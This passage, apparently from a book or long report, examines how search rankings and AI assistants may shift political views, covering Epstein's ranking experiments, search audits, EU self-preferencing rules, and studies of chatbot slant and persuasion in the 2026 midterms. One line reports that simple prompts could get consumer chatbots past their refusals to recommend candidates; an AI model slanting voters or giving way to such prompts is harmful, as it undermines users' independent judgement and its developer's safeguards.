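In the online experiment, 700 people saw the ranking that favoured Gillard, and 317 of them had supported her beforehand. Another 700 saw the ranking that favoured Abbott, and 384 of them had supported him beforehand. So x is 317 + 384 = 701. After the search, these numbers rose to 489 and 472, so x′ is 961. The VMP is therefore (961 − 701) / 701, or 37.1%.

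### How large the effect is

The favoured candidates gained 260 votes among 1,400 people, a net shift of about 19 percentage points. The VMP is twice as large, at 37.1%, because it divides the gain by the candidates' original supporters, who made up only half of the groups. It is therefore not the share of people who changed their minds. Zweig points out in *Watching the watchers* that VMP can even exceed 100%. A candidate who goes from 200 votes to 420, for example, has a VMP of 110%.

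Gillard gained 44 votes among the 700 people in the control group, who saw the balanced ranking, which suggests that the pages were slightly more persuasive for her than for Abbott. With this change subtracted, each biased ranking still moved its group by 18 or 19 points. The 2016 campaign advertisements changed planned votes by less than one point on average, though their viewers knew the candidates far better than most participants here knew Gillard or Abbott.

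Zweig objects that VMP adds together the effects of favouring each candidate, although a real company would favour only one. This isn't quite right for the two-candidate experiments, because the formula also adds together both candidates' original supporters, so the result is an average. Her criticism of how people have used the figures is more persuasive. In India, the favoured candidates gained a net 77 votes among 2,150 participants, or 3.6 percentage points. Zweig puts the effect at between 2% and 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.

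Epstein and Robertson's headline claims are much larger. They say biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some groups. In India they reached 19.8% only by leaving out participants who had moved away from the candidate their ranking favoured. They reasoned that a search company could identify such people and not show them the biased ranking. But almost any persuasion looks stronger if researchers exclude the people on whom it backfired. The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the online experiment, one of many subgroups they examined. Zweig warns that anyone who examines enough small groups will find a large effect in one by chance.

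Even a few points could decide a close election. Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn in a two-candidate race as

W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of them are undecided and VMP is 25%, then W is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2% of the vote. VMP is a suitable measure here, because each voter who switches between two evenly matched candidates changes the margin by two votes. With the Indian figure of 10.6%, the margin falls to about 0.8%, or somewhat less in a three-candidate race. However, the formula assumes that every undecided voter with internet access sees the biased ranking and that nothing else offsets its effect.

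Those assumptions matter because participants in the American experiments had almost no other source of information about the candidates. When people know more, the effect seems to shrink. In the online experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. It was lower still in India, where voters could also hear from parties, newspapers and friends. The Indian experiment differed from the others in several ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that rival sources protected people, but the lower figure is what one would expect if Mill's argument for open discussion is right.

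Epstein and Robertson reply that if one company controls most searches, rivals can't use search to counter a biased ranking. They compare this to a country where Fox News is the only television network. The comparison fits search results but not the whole campaign, since a candidate whom Google ranked unfairly could still appear on television and knock on doors.

Each participant also used Kadoodle only once. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect might last only hours, but argue that real voters could see biased results repeatedly for months. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, from Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce larger and larger shifts. That answers part of the objection, but during an election people also see content biased the other way.

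### Warnings and independent tests

Users who can't detect a biased ranking could be warned about it. Epstein and colleagues tested this shortly before Britain's 2015 general election with 3,600 people, most of them American, who researched David Cameron and Ed Miliband on a mock search engine. Without a warning, vote manipulation power (VMP) was 39.0%. A banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured reduced it to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result showing whom it favoured reduced it to 13.8%.

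These warnings worked better than the "Sponsored" labels in the experiment with chatbots that sold books. One likely reason is that the detailed warnings showed people where to find the other side, and participants who saw them clicked on more of the lower-ranked results. The bookseller's labels couldn't do this because the chatbot itself described the alternatives. Noticing the bias didn't protect participants. Without a warning, VMP was 67.9% among the few who noticed it and 36.8% among the rest, perhaps because those who noticed took a high ranking as a sign of quality.

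Only a ranking that alternated between the candidates removed the effect. Epstein and colleagues compare this alternation to an equal-time rule, but it was the experiment's control condition, so the finding mainly confirms that the biased order caused the shift. It doesn't show that a search company could apply such a rule to every political question.

Epstein's group has repeated the basic result several times, including a VMP of 44.1% in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022). *This Is Not What We Ordered*, by Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), reports that independent researchers have also found that biased results can change opinions on subjects such as vaccination and medical treatment. To help explain why, Draws's team showed people with mild opinions on debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, ten results, half for and half against. They varied how strongly the order favoured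 one side, but this made no difference to how opinions changed.

Draws and colleagues suggest that people adopt whichever view is more common among the pages they read. This would explain the results from San Diego, where at least five of the six pages on the first screen favoured the same candidate. A biased ranking may therefore persuade people by filling the first page with one side, so they never reach the other. If so, a search company could avoid much of the effect by including both sides on the first page, in any order.

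People with firm opinions may react differently. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) gave opinionated participants biased search results on debated topics. They read more material that opposed their views but interacted less with the results, and 19% abandoned the search. The researchers think a backfire effect probably caused this, though some participants may have lost interest.

### What real search results show

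Ronald Robertson, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, later studied Google itself. For *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Nature, 2023), he and his colleagues recorded the search results that American volunteers saw around the 2018 and 2020 elections, the links they clicked, and the other sites they visited. In both years, participants chose more partisan and unreliable news than Google had shown them. The researchers concluded that users' own choices, more than Google's ranking, explained how much of this news they read.

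The study is evidence against the idea that Google pushes people towards partisan news. It doesn't rule out subtler bias, because it rated whole news sites rather than individual articles, and a mainstream newspaper can publish a story that helps one candidate. The results also depended partly on what people chose to search for.

*Bias or Balance?* (Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski, 2026) reports an audit of political positions in search results, conducted before the 2024 European Parliament election. The researchers took 38 statements from Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that helps voters compare their views with those of the parties. They turned the statements, such as that the EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes, into queries and collected the top ten results from Google and Bing. Students then judged whether each page agreed with the statement, disagreed or was neutral.

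About half the pages were neutral, 51% on Google and 46% on Bing. Of Google's pages, 21% agreed with the statement and 13% disagreed, compared with 36% and 5% of Bing's. The researchers then entered the majority position for each statement into Wahl-O-Mat, as if the search engine were a voter. Google's results matched the centre-left Social Democrats 57% of the time, and both the centre-right Christian Democrats and the far-right Alternative for Germany 47% of the time. The best match, at 92%, was a party devoted to research on ageing, which had answered every question neutrally.

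The slight lean to the left is uncertain. Five students judged each page but often disagreed, and the wording of the queries may have favoured pages that agreed with the statements. Even if the lean is real, the companies may not have intended it. Most of the results came from public authorities and news organisations, so the rankings may reflect what those sources publish. The audit didn't measure whether the results changed anyone's vote.

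Epstein's claim that Google shifted 2.6 million votes in 2016 draws on both experiments and audits, but it needs more evidence than either provides. He would have to establish that Google's results favoured Clinton, that enough undecided voters saw them, and that the effects he measured in experiments lasted until election day despite everything else those voters heard. To show manipulation, he would also need evidence that Google intended the bias. His group now records search results from the computers of thousands of voters, which could help show whether results lean one way. But Epstein and Robertson acknowledged in 2015 that an algorithm could favour a candidate without any instruction from the company. Experiments have shown that biased rankings can influence undecided people, but audits have not shown that Google has used such rankings to change an election.

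Under Lazar's definition, however, unused power is still power, so nobody has to prove that Google has rigged an election before asking why it should be able to rig one.

### Should a search engine be neutral?

In *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), the legal scholars Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued for public oversight of search engines. They thought that search companies could distort public debate, harm businesses that depend on being found, and limit people's ability to make informed choices. They didn't expect competition to prevent this, because a few companies dominated search and users can't compare the results they get with those they should have got. Publishing the ranking rules could help website owners push poor pages to the top, but they argued that officials could examine the rules in confidence, so regulation need not expose trade secrets.

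Search neutrality goes further and would require a company to rank results without favouring its own interests or views. James Grimmelmann, also a legal scholar, objects in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) that search engines exist to treat websites differently. A user wants the most relevant pages, but relevance depends on what the user is looking for. Someone who searches for "jaguar" may want the animal or the car. No neutral standard can determine which should come first, and a regulator that chose the order would only be replacing the company's judgment with its own.

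Political questions make the difficulty worse. Schultheiß and colleagues warn that equal treatment can create a false balance, although an equal-time rule seems fair for two candidates. If half the results for a query about climate policy came from people who deny that humans are warming the planet, users would get a misleading picture of the evidence. Hand's criterion for teachers could help, since it calls for balance only on questions where reasonable people can disagree, but someone has to decide which questions those are.

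Grimmelmann's objection is convincing against a general duty of neutrality, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to Google. If no ranking is neutral, whoever designs one has to make contestable judgments for everyone who uses it, which makes it more reasonable to ask who should make them. The objection also doesn't excuse a company that ranks pages in an order it doesn't believe is useful. In *Speech Engines* (2014), Grimmelmann compares a search engine to an adviser that should be loyal to its users. On this view, the company may use its own judgment about relevance but may not secretly put its own interests first.

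### Rankings as opinions

American courts have mostly protected search companies' judgments. In 2002 Google lowered the PageRank score of Search King, a company that arranged for businesses to advertise on highly ranked websites. Search King sued, claiming that Google had done this to harm its business. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the case. It held that a PageRank score is an opinion about a website's significance, which nobody can prove false, and that the First Amendment protects it even if Google lowered the score on purpose.

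In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), eight New York residents who wrote in support of democracy in China sued Baidu, the largest Chinese search company, for excluding their work from its search results in the United States. They said it did so at the request of the Chinese government. A federal judge in New York compared Baidu to a newspaper editor and relied on the Supreme Court's decision in favour of the Miami Herald. He held that Baidu had a right to leave out views it disfavoured, just as the writers had a right to express them. He also noted that users who disliked Baidu's results could easily use Google or Bing instead.

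This comparison with editors supports the parity argument, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that readers usually know an editorial expresses an opinion, while Google told the public that its rankings were objective and told a court that they were opinions. Both statements can be true if Google applies its own standards consistently, but a user who has heard only the first is less likely to question the results. The second is that Americans can leave Baidu much more easily than Google, which had 86% of the search market in both the United States and Germany in June 2024, according to figures cited by Schultheiß and colleagues. Users who know they have a reason to leave Google can still switch to Bing in seconds, but a website that Google ranks far down can't move its audience there.

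The rulings also leave open whether a search company is entitled to its influence in any other sense. As Scanlon noted, a constitutional right to speak doesn't settle what private parties owe each other.

### Europe's rule against self-preferencing

European regulators have focused on whether Google favours its own services. The European Commission brought a competition case in 2010, and in 2017 it fined the company €2.42 billion for ranking its own shopping comparison service above competing ones. The EU's highest court rejected Google's appeal. *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) recounts how the EU then banned such self-preferencing in its Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest technology companies.

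On July 23, 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in search and €430 million for a separate breach in its app store. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) covers services such as shopping comparison and searches for flights, trains and places to stay. The Commission found that Google displayed its own services at the top of the page or with more prominent images and filters, and did not treat other companies' similar services the same way. It ordered Google to comply within 60 days or risk further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, according to IT-Online's *Google hit with $1bn fine in Europe* (2026).

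Google had already begun testing changes before the decision, and said afterwards it was considering an appeal. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argued that the ruling would harm European businesses and consumers. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said "the best products should succeed because they're better", according to Kirkwood. The Commission and Google are still discussing how the decision should apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which add AI-written answers to search.

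The rule avoids much of Grimmelmann's objection because regulators don't have to decide which hotel website is most relevant. They only have to check whether Google holds its own service and a similar one to the same standard. The rule also resembles the duty of loyalty he describes, since an adviser who secretly recommends her own products has a conflict of interest regardless of their quality.

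For the same reason, the ban offers little protection against political bias. Google could bury every page that supported a particular party without favouring its own services. The Digital Markets Act also requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking, which might help a business that lost visitors, but it contains no standard for treating political views fairly.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, comes closer to addressing Epstein's concern. It requires the largest search companies to assess whether their services endanger public debate or elections, and to reduce any serious risks they find. A company that discovered a bias against one party might therefore have to reduce it. But the law doesn't require equal prominence for opposing views, and the company still chooses how to rank them.

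## How a developer's choices reach a user's beliefs

A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote, but an assistant writes its own answer. The assistant's developer therefore has more ways to influence what users read, and answers can also be slanted in ways nobody at the company chose. If a user asks whether the United States should keep the death penalty, the developer couldn't easily defend a one-sided answer as simply accurate, because people who agree on the facts about executions can still disagree on this question.

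### From training data to an answer

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Text on the death penalty might include court rulings, newspaper columns, academic studies and arguments on Reddit. The developer decides what to collect and what to filter out, but the opinions in the text come from the people who wrote it. If opponents of the death penalty have written more essays than supporters, the model will probably produce the opponents' arguments more readily.

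A chatbot can pick up opinions from its training data that conflict with its developer's stated intentions. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built its Arya model on conservative principles. But in a June 2026 Washington Post test, half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The article suggests that Grok also leans left on many subjects because its developer, xAI, trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers.

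The developer then fine-tunes the model. In one common method, people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The company chooses the raters and writes their instructions, but the raters' own tastes also shape the model. Raters who like compassionate answers may teach a model to oppose executions even if nobody asked them about the death penalty. Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, found that models favoured the Democratic presidential nominee more strongly after fine-tuning than before it, so developers seem to add to the slant a model already has. They could also reduce it, since Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, reports that relatively cheap fine-tuning on politically skewed text can move a model to the left, the right or the centre.

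A developer has the most control over its behaviour document, since it writes every word. It can use the document to write training examples and grade answers. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, both ask for balance on contested political questions. But the political economist Andrew Hall argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that, without better tools for measuring bias, technology executives are effectively left to decide their models' ideological direction. Training may also fail to produce the behaviour the document describes. In the Post's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty. Companies run their own tests of neutrality, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the methods are opaque.

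A developer can change a model's answers through the system prompt, without retraining it. Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, tested this by asking models to take a neutral stance, and found that the instruction made many models' answers seem less biased. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two answers on the death penalty, from different models. An Alibaba model answering without the instruction favoured abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, while a Google model given the instruction presented strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

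Many assistants also search the web before they answer. The model writes the query, whereas people who use a search engine write their own. A search for wrongful convictions will find different pages than a search for the families of murder victims. The developer decides which search service to use and which publishers to pay for content, but it also takes on those sources' errors. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which tests how models handle search results about the midterm elections, includes an article that misattributed views about the September 11 attacks to a Senate candidate.

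### The same question to two models

A study of the 2026 midterms suggests how much the search can matter. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. It sent the questions through the application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model without going through the consumer app. It told the models to give one name and not to hedge.

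OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. GPT more often searched for healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three.

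Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races, chose the Republican in one and declined to answer in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, the numbers set during training, while Grok's depends on its search terms and sources.

His conclusion is convincing for GPT, but three answers are too few to reveal a preference in Grok. The Grok result mainly shows that the model rarely named anyone without search. Hidden instructions may also have affected Grok's answers. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens, or short pieces of text, that the researchers could not see or remove.

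### How researchers measure slant

Convovo's figures are extreme partly because the prompt ruled out a balanced answer. The Washington Post instead put political questions to six models and checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 57%. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers.

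The Decoder objects that on some of these topics, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer would distort the facts. This may excuse some of the one-sided answers, but not those about taxes on the wealthy. A high score for balance isn't always a sign of quality. For example, Gemini was the only model that offered an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory.

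The Post's test depends on someone deciding which arguments count as left-leaning. In their earlier study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall left this judgment to readers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. This agreement makes the finding harder to dismiss as a partisan complaint, but it measures perception, and Hall acknowledges that readers may see bias in an accurate answer.

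Stray and colleagues defined a neutral answer by how much each side of an issue approves of it. They asked 7,434 people to rate answers on 20 issues that divide Americans, and recorded which side of each issue the raters were on. The researchers first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

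Suppose 40% of death penalty supporters and 70% of opponents approve of one answer about the death penalty, 50% of each approve of a second, and 58% of supporters and 60% of opponents approve of a third. The second answer has no gap in approval between the sides, but both sides approve of the third more, so the third is the neutral one. In practice, answers with a short paragraph for each side met this standard most often. On average, people's approval of these answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side, so developers can't easily blame one-sided answers on what users want.

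The test results are much more consistent for OpenAI's models than for Grok. The table includes a test by the evaluation company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to four assistants, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026).

| Test | OpenAI's models | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings, 2025 | Most left-leaning of eight companies | Second most left-leaning |
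| Washington Post, June 2026 | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Only left-leaning arguments in 40% |
| Approval from each side, 20 issues | Liberals approved more | Varied by issue, with no overall liberal lean |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Slanted answers leaned left | Slanted answers leaned right |
| Convovo, with search | Democrat in 97% of answers | Republican in 92% |
| Convovo, without search | Democrat in 24 of 30 races | Declined in 27 of 30 races |

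These tests used different versions of Grok, and versions can differ sharply. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked Grok about abortion in the voice of a strongly liberal user. When Grok answered, its average position in July 2026 was far from its average in February. Anyone who claims that an assistant leans left or right therefore needs to specify the version, the question and whether the model could search.

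The results extend beyond American politics. In Sweden, six chatbots' answers tended to converge on the positions of the largest party, the Social Democrats, according to *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Danish researchers found popular chatbots favoured certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

### What people see in the app

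OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested an API, not the product most people use. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok had both declined to answer when Convovo asked the same question, although Parikh said simple prompts could get around these refusals.

Just before the midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested the ChatGPT app itself. They recruited 160 users in five states with close Senate races and had each ask the same political questions through their own account. According to the center's preliminary analysis, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

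A week after the election, the researchers asked 167 users to repeat the questions in the past tense. In 34 of 616 answers, ChatGPT now named the candidate, usually a Democrat, who would have suited the user better, according to Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). Before the vote, 78% of its answers about how to vote cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had added to ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. The researchers can't tell whether the change in advice came from the end of the election, the past tense or the missing source.

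Assistants showed much less restraint in a Yale study. About 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly talked to one of four assistants about their state's Senate race. When users asked for a choice without giving their views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT named one in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"). The Princeton questions mentioned only one priority, such as the cost of living, so ChatGPT may be more likely to recommend a candidate as users reveal more about themselves. The Yale researchers didn't measure whether the recommendations favoured a party.

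An answer can also favor one side without naming anyone. The Princeton researchers had two AI models rate each answer from −3 (Democratic side) to +3 (Republican side). On one set of news questions, the answers averaged about −0.9 both before and after the election. The ratings may overstate the lean to the left, because *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models often label neutral articles as left-leaning.

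The Princeton researchers also compared ChatGPT's answers with its memory of past conversations turned on and off. Before the election, turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by roughly a tenth of a point. Any general bias in the AI judges should largely cancel out, since they rated both sets of answers. OpenAI chose to give ChatGPT a memory, but nothing in the study suggests that the company intended this shift.

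### When nobody tells the model to persuade

An assistant's slant matters less if users ignore it. In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers instruct the model to persuade, so the results show how much a model can change people's minds when someone wants it to, but not how much an ordinary answer about the death penalty changes anyone's view.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to ordinary use in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions influenced what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The experiment used GPT-3, which is primitive by current standards.

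To study political decisions, Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) gave Democrats and Republicans an ordinary, liberal-biased or conservative-biased version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its view than those who used the ordinary one, according to the University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views*. The biased versions also affected how participants divided a public budget. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) notes that the biased versions differed in how they framed issues, for example in terms of security or fairness, rather than in their persuasion techniques. An assistant could frame the death penalty as a matter of security or of fairness without telling anyone what to think.

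In both experiments, however, the researchers biased the model on purpose, and the bias may have been stronger than an ordinary assistant's. Potter and colleagues instead used models as their developers had released them. They had 935 registered American voters discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, without asking the models to favour anyone. After five exchanges, the Democratic nominee's lead among participants had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence that an unplanned slant can affect votes, but only about 2% of participants would have had to switch candidates to produce the change, since each switch counts twice in the lead. The experiment also doesn't show whether the change lasted until election day.

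Some influence may be unrelated to party politics. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with an AI model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus. The shift occurred with models from three providers, and how favourably people rated their model didn't explain it. It may therefore come from something that assistants share and that no single developer chose.

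Telling users about a slant seems to offer only partial protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which a chatbot argued against common misconceptions. Warning participants that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 23% to 28%. Fisher and colleagues found that participants who recognised a model's bias were hardly less affected by it. A developer that disclosed its assistant's slant would meet O'Neill's demand for a known source, but would probably still have much of the same influence.

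## Scale and the difficulty of avoiding AI systems

A slant that moves one user in a hundred could matter a great deal in an assistant with a billion users, even though it would hardly matter in one with a thousand. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). It had passed a billion in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). By comparison, The New York Times has more than 12 million subscribers, and the BBC put its weekly worldwide audience at about 450 million in 2025.

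Critics of AI developers also say that people can't easily avoid AI systems. This claim is separate from the one about scale, because people can freely choose a very popular source or be required to use one with a tiny audience.

### What people use assistants for

In February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used AI chatbots. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) reports the share who used each of the main chatbots.

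| Assistant | Share of US adults who use it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% |
| Copilot | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% |
| Grok | 8% |
| Claude | 6% |

Far fewer people use chatbots for news or politics. In the same survey, 13% of adults said they got news from chatbots. In October, 8% said they were using them for information about the midterm elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Most of these people wanted to know where candidates stood or whether something they had heard was true. Only 40% of them, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to vote.

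Figures from other countries are similar. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. In the same international survey, 52% used television news and 51% used news organisations' websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

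Google Search also remains much larger than any assistant. It handles about 16 billion queries a day, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026). OpenAI claims that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, but The Free Press Journal notes that the company hasn't explained how it made the comparison.

### How many votes an assistant could move

A rough estimate of a persuader's effect multiplies three numbers:

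people moved = users × share who ask about the matter × share persuaded

Of 260 million American adults, 8% ask chatbots about the election. If the answers persuaded 1% of those who ask, they would persuade 208,000 people. A newspaper with 3 million readers would persuade 300,000 at a rate of 10%, which is roughly the lowest estimate for the British papers that switched to Labour in 1997. The newspaper has a larger effect with a much smaller audience, partly because its readers see the endorsement without having to ask for it.

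The comparison could easily reverse. If the share persuaded stays at 1%, assistants persuade more people than the newspaper once about 11.5% of adults ask them about the election.

| Share of adults who ask | Share of those persuaded | People moved |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1% | 208,000 |
| 11.5% | 1% | About 300,000 |
| 15% | 1% | 390,000 |
| 8% | 2% | 416,000 |
| 25% | 1% | 650,000 |

Americans under 50 are already close to that threshold, at 11%. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots, though people don't always do what they tell pollsters they will. A persuasion rate of 2% is also plausible, since Potter and colleagues' experiment implies about that rate.

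Use of AI systems may not keep growing. Press Gazette reports that the use of chatbots for news is not rising in Britain or the United States, and Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports that only 1% of Americans turn to them first for breaking news. But people also read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. Pew found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. If half of those readers (78 million people) saw a summary about a candidate and one in 250 were persuaded, that would be 312,000 people.

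These totals apply only if all assistants move people in the same direction. Some have opposite slants, as GPT and Grok did when researchers asked them to choose candidates. If ChatGPT handled three-quarters of the conversations and Grok the rest, and each persuaded 1% of its users to support opposing parties, ChatGPT would move 156,000 people and Grok 52,000, for a net effect of 104,000. Rival newspapers offset each other in the same way. The total for all assistants therefore overstates how much any one developer can affect an election.

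### Whether size creates a demand for legitimacy

Size is neither necessary nor sufficient for a demand for legitimacy. A village school with 20 pupils has to answer to a public authority for what it teaches, while a cookery writer with 20 million readers changes what families eat without asking anyone. If an AI assistant did move more votes than any newspaper, its developer would have more influence but would not obviously owe a different kind of justification.

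Of Lazar's three values, scale matters only to collective self-government. If a developer has power over a user, that user's complaints about liberty and equality are the same whether she is the only user or one of a billion. But a pamphlet that persuades half of its 200 readers can't determine the terms on which a whole society lives, while a source that most voters consult might. A critic who relies on collective self-government therefore needs evidence that the system reaches many people.

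Even then, the number of people seems to matter less than what else they hear. If a billion people each consulted an assistant and three independent rivals, and the rivals then closed, the complaint against the assistant's developer would become much stronger, even though the assistant still had the same billion users.

Ordinary failures matter more when a developer is large. An error in an answer about voter registration does more harm if ten million people read it, so a large developer should test more carefully than a small one. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it doesn't require them to show a mandate.

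### Whether people can do without assistants

For now, most people can avoid chatbots. About half of American adults don't use them, and 60% of those non-users cite lack of interest as a major reason. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that roughly seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

The argument is stronger for search. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 to see how often Google answered with an AI Overview, its AI-written summary. These summaries appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that produced one rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were identical, the increase reflects changes Google made, not changes in what people searched for. The percentages don't describe all real searches, and the rate varied by type of query. In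 the seven countries that had the summaries from the start, 74% of queries phrased as questions produced one in 2025, compared with 15% of queries that only looked for a particular website.

People who had used Google for years thus began to receive AI-written answers without choosing an assistant. French users did not, because Google had left France out. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, the company is now combining its AI features and traditional search into one product. This may make the AI answers harder to avoid. Some people also don't recognise these answers, so they can't decide to stop using them. In Pew's February survey, 10% of adults weren't sure whether they had ever read an AI summary.

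Anyone who does notice can scroll down to the links, but few seem to. Aral and colleagues cite an analysis in which users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, since they may appear more often for simple questions that need no further reading. Most of these users could easily leave, so the problem is more that they don't see a reason to.

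Companies also build assistants into products that people already use. Google puts Gemini on Android phones, Meta has added Meta AI to WhatsApp, and Microsoft has added Copilot to Word and Excel. This gives these companies an advantage over rivals whose assistants people have to seek out, but apparently not a decisive one. Far more Americans use ChatGPT than use Copilot or Meta AI, despite the enormous audiences of Microsoft's and Meta's other products, and most people seem able to ignore the Meta AI button in WhatsApp.

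### The cost of switching

People who use an assistant may find it harder to leave over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have it. The West Virginia voter NPR interviewed uses it for meal planning and job hunting as well as politics. In a conversation lasting hours, he told it that he usually votes for Republicans but not for those in Donald Trump's movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. If he moved to Claude, he would have to explain all this again to get advice that suited him as well.

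This is a nuisance, but much easier than leaving a church that your family and employer belong to. He could ask ChatGPT to summarise what it remembers about him and paste the summary into another assistant. OpenAI lets users download their conversations, and European data protection law gives people a right to move data they have provided from one company to another. Money is seldom an obstacle either, since just over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users pay for it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report on a company briefing.

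Many people use more than one assistant. In Pew's survey, 49% of adults use a chatbot, and the shares using each of the six assistants add up to 113%, so the average user has about two. Someone with both ChatGPT and Gemini on her phone can compare their answers on housing policy in a minute. In 1947, most American cities had no competing local dailies for readers to compare.

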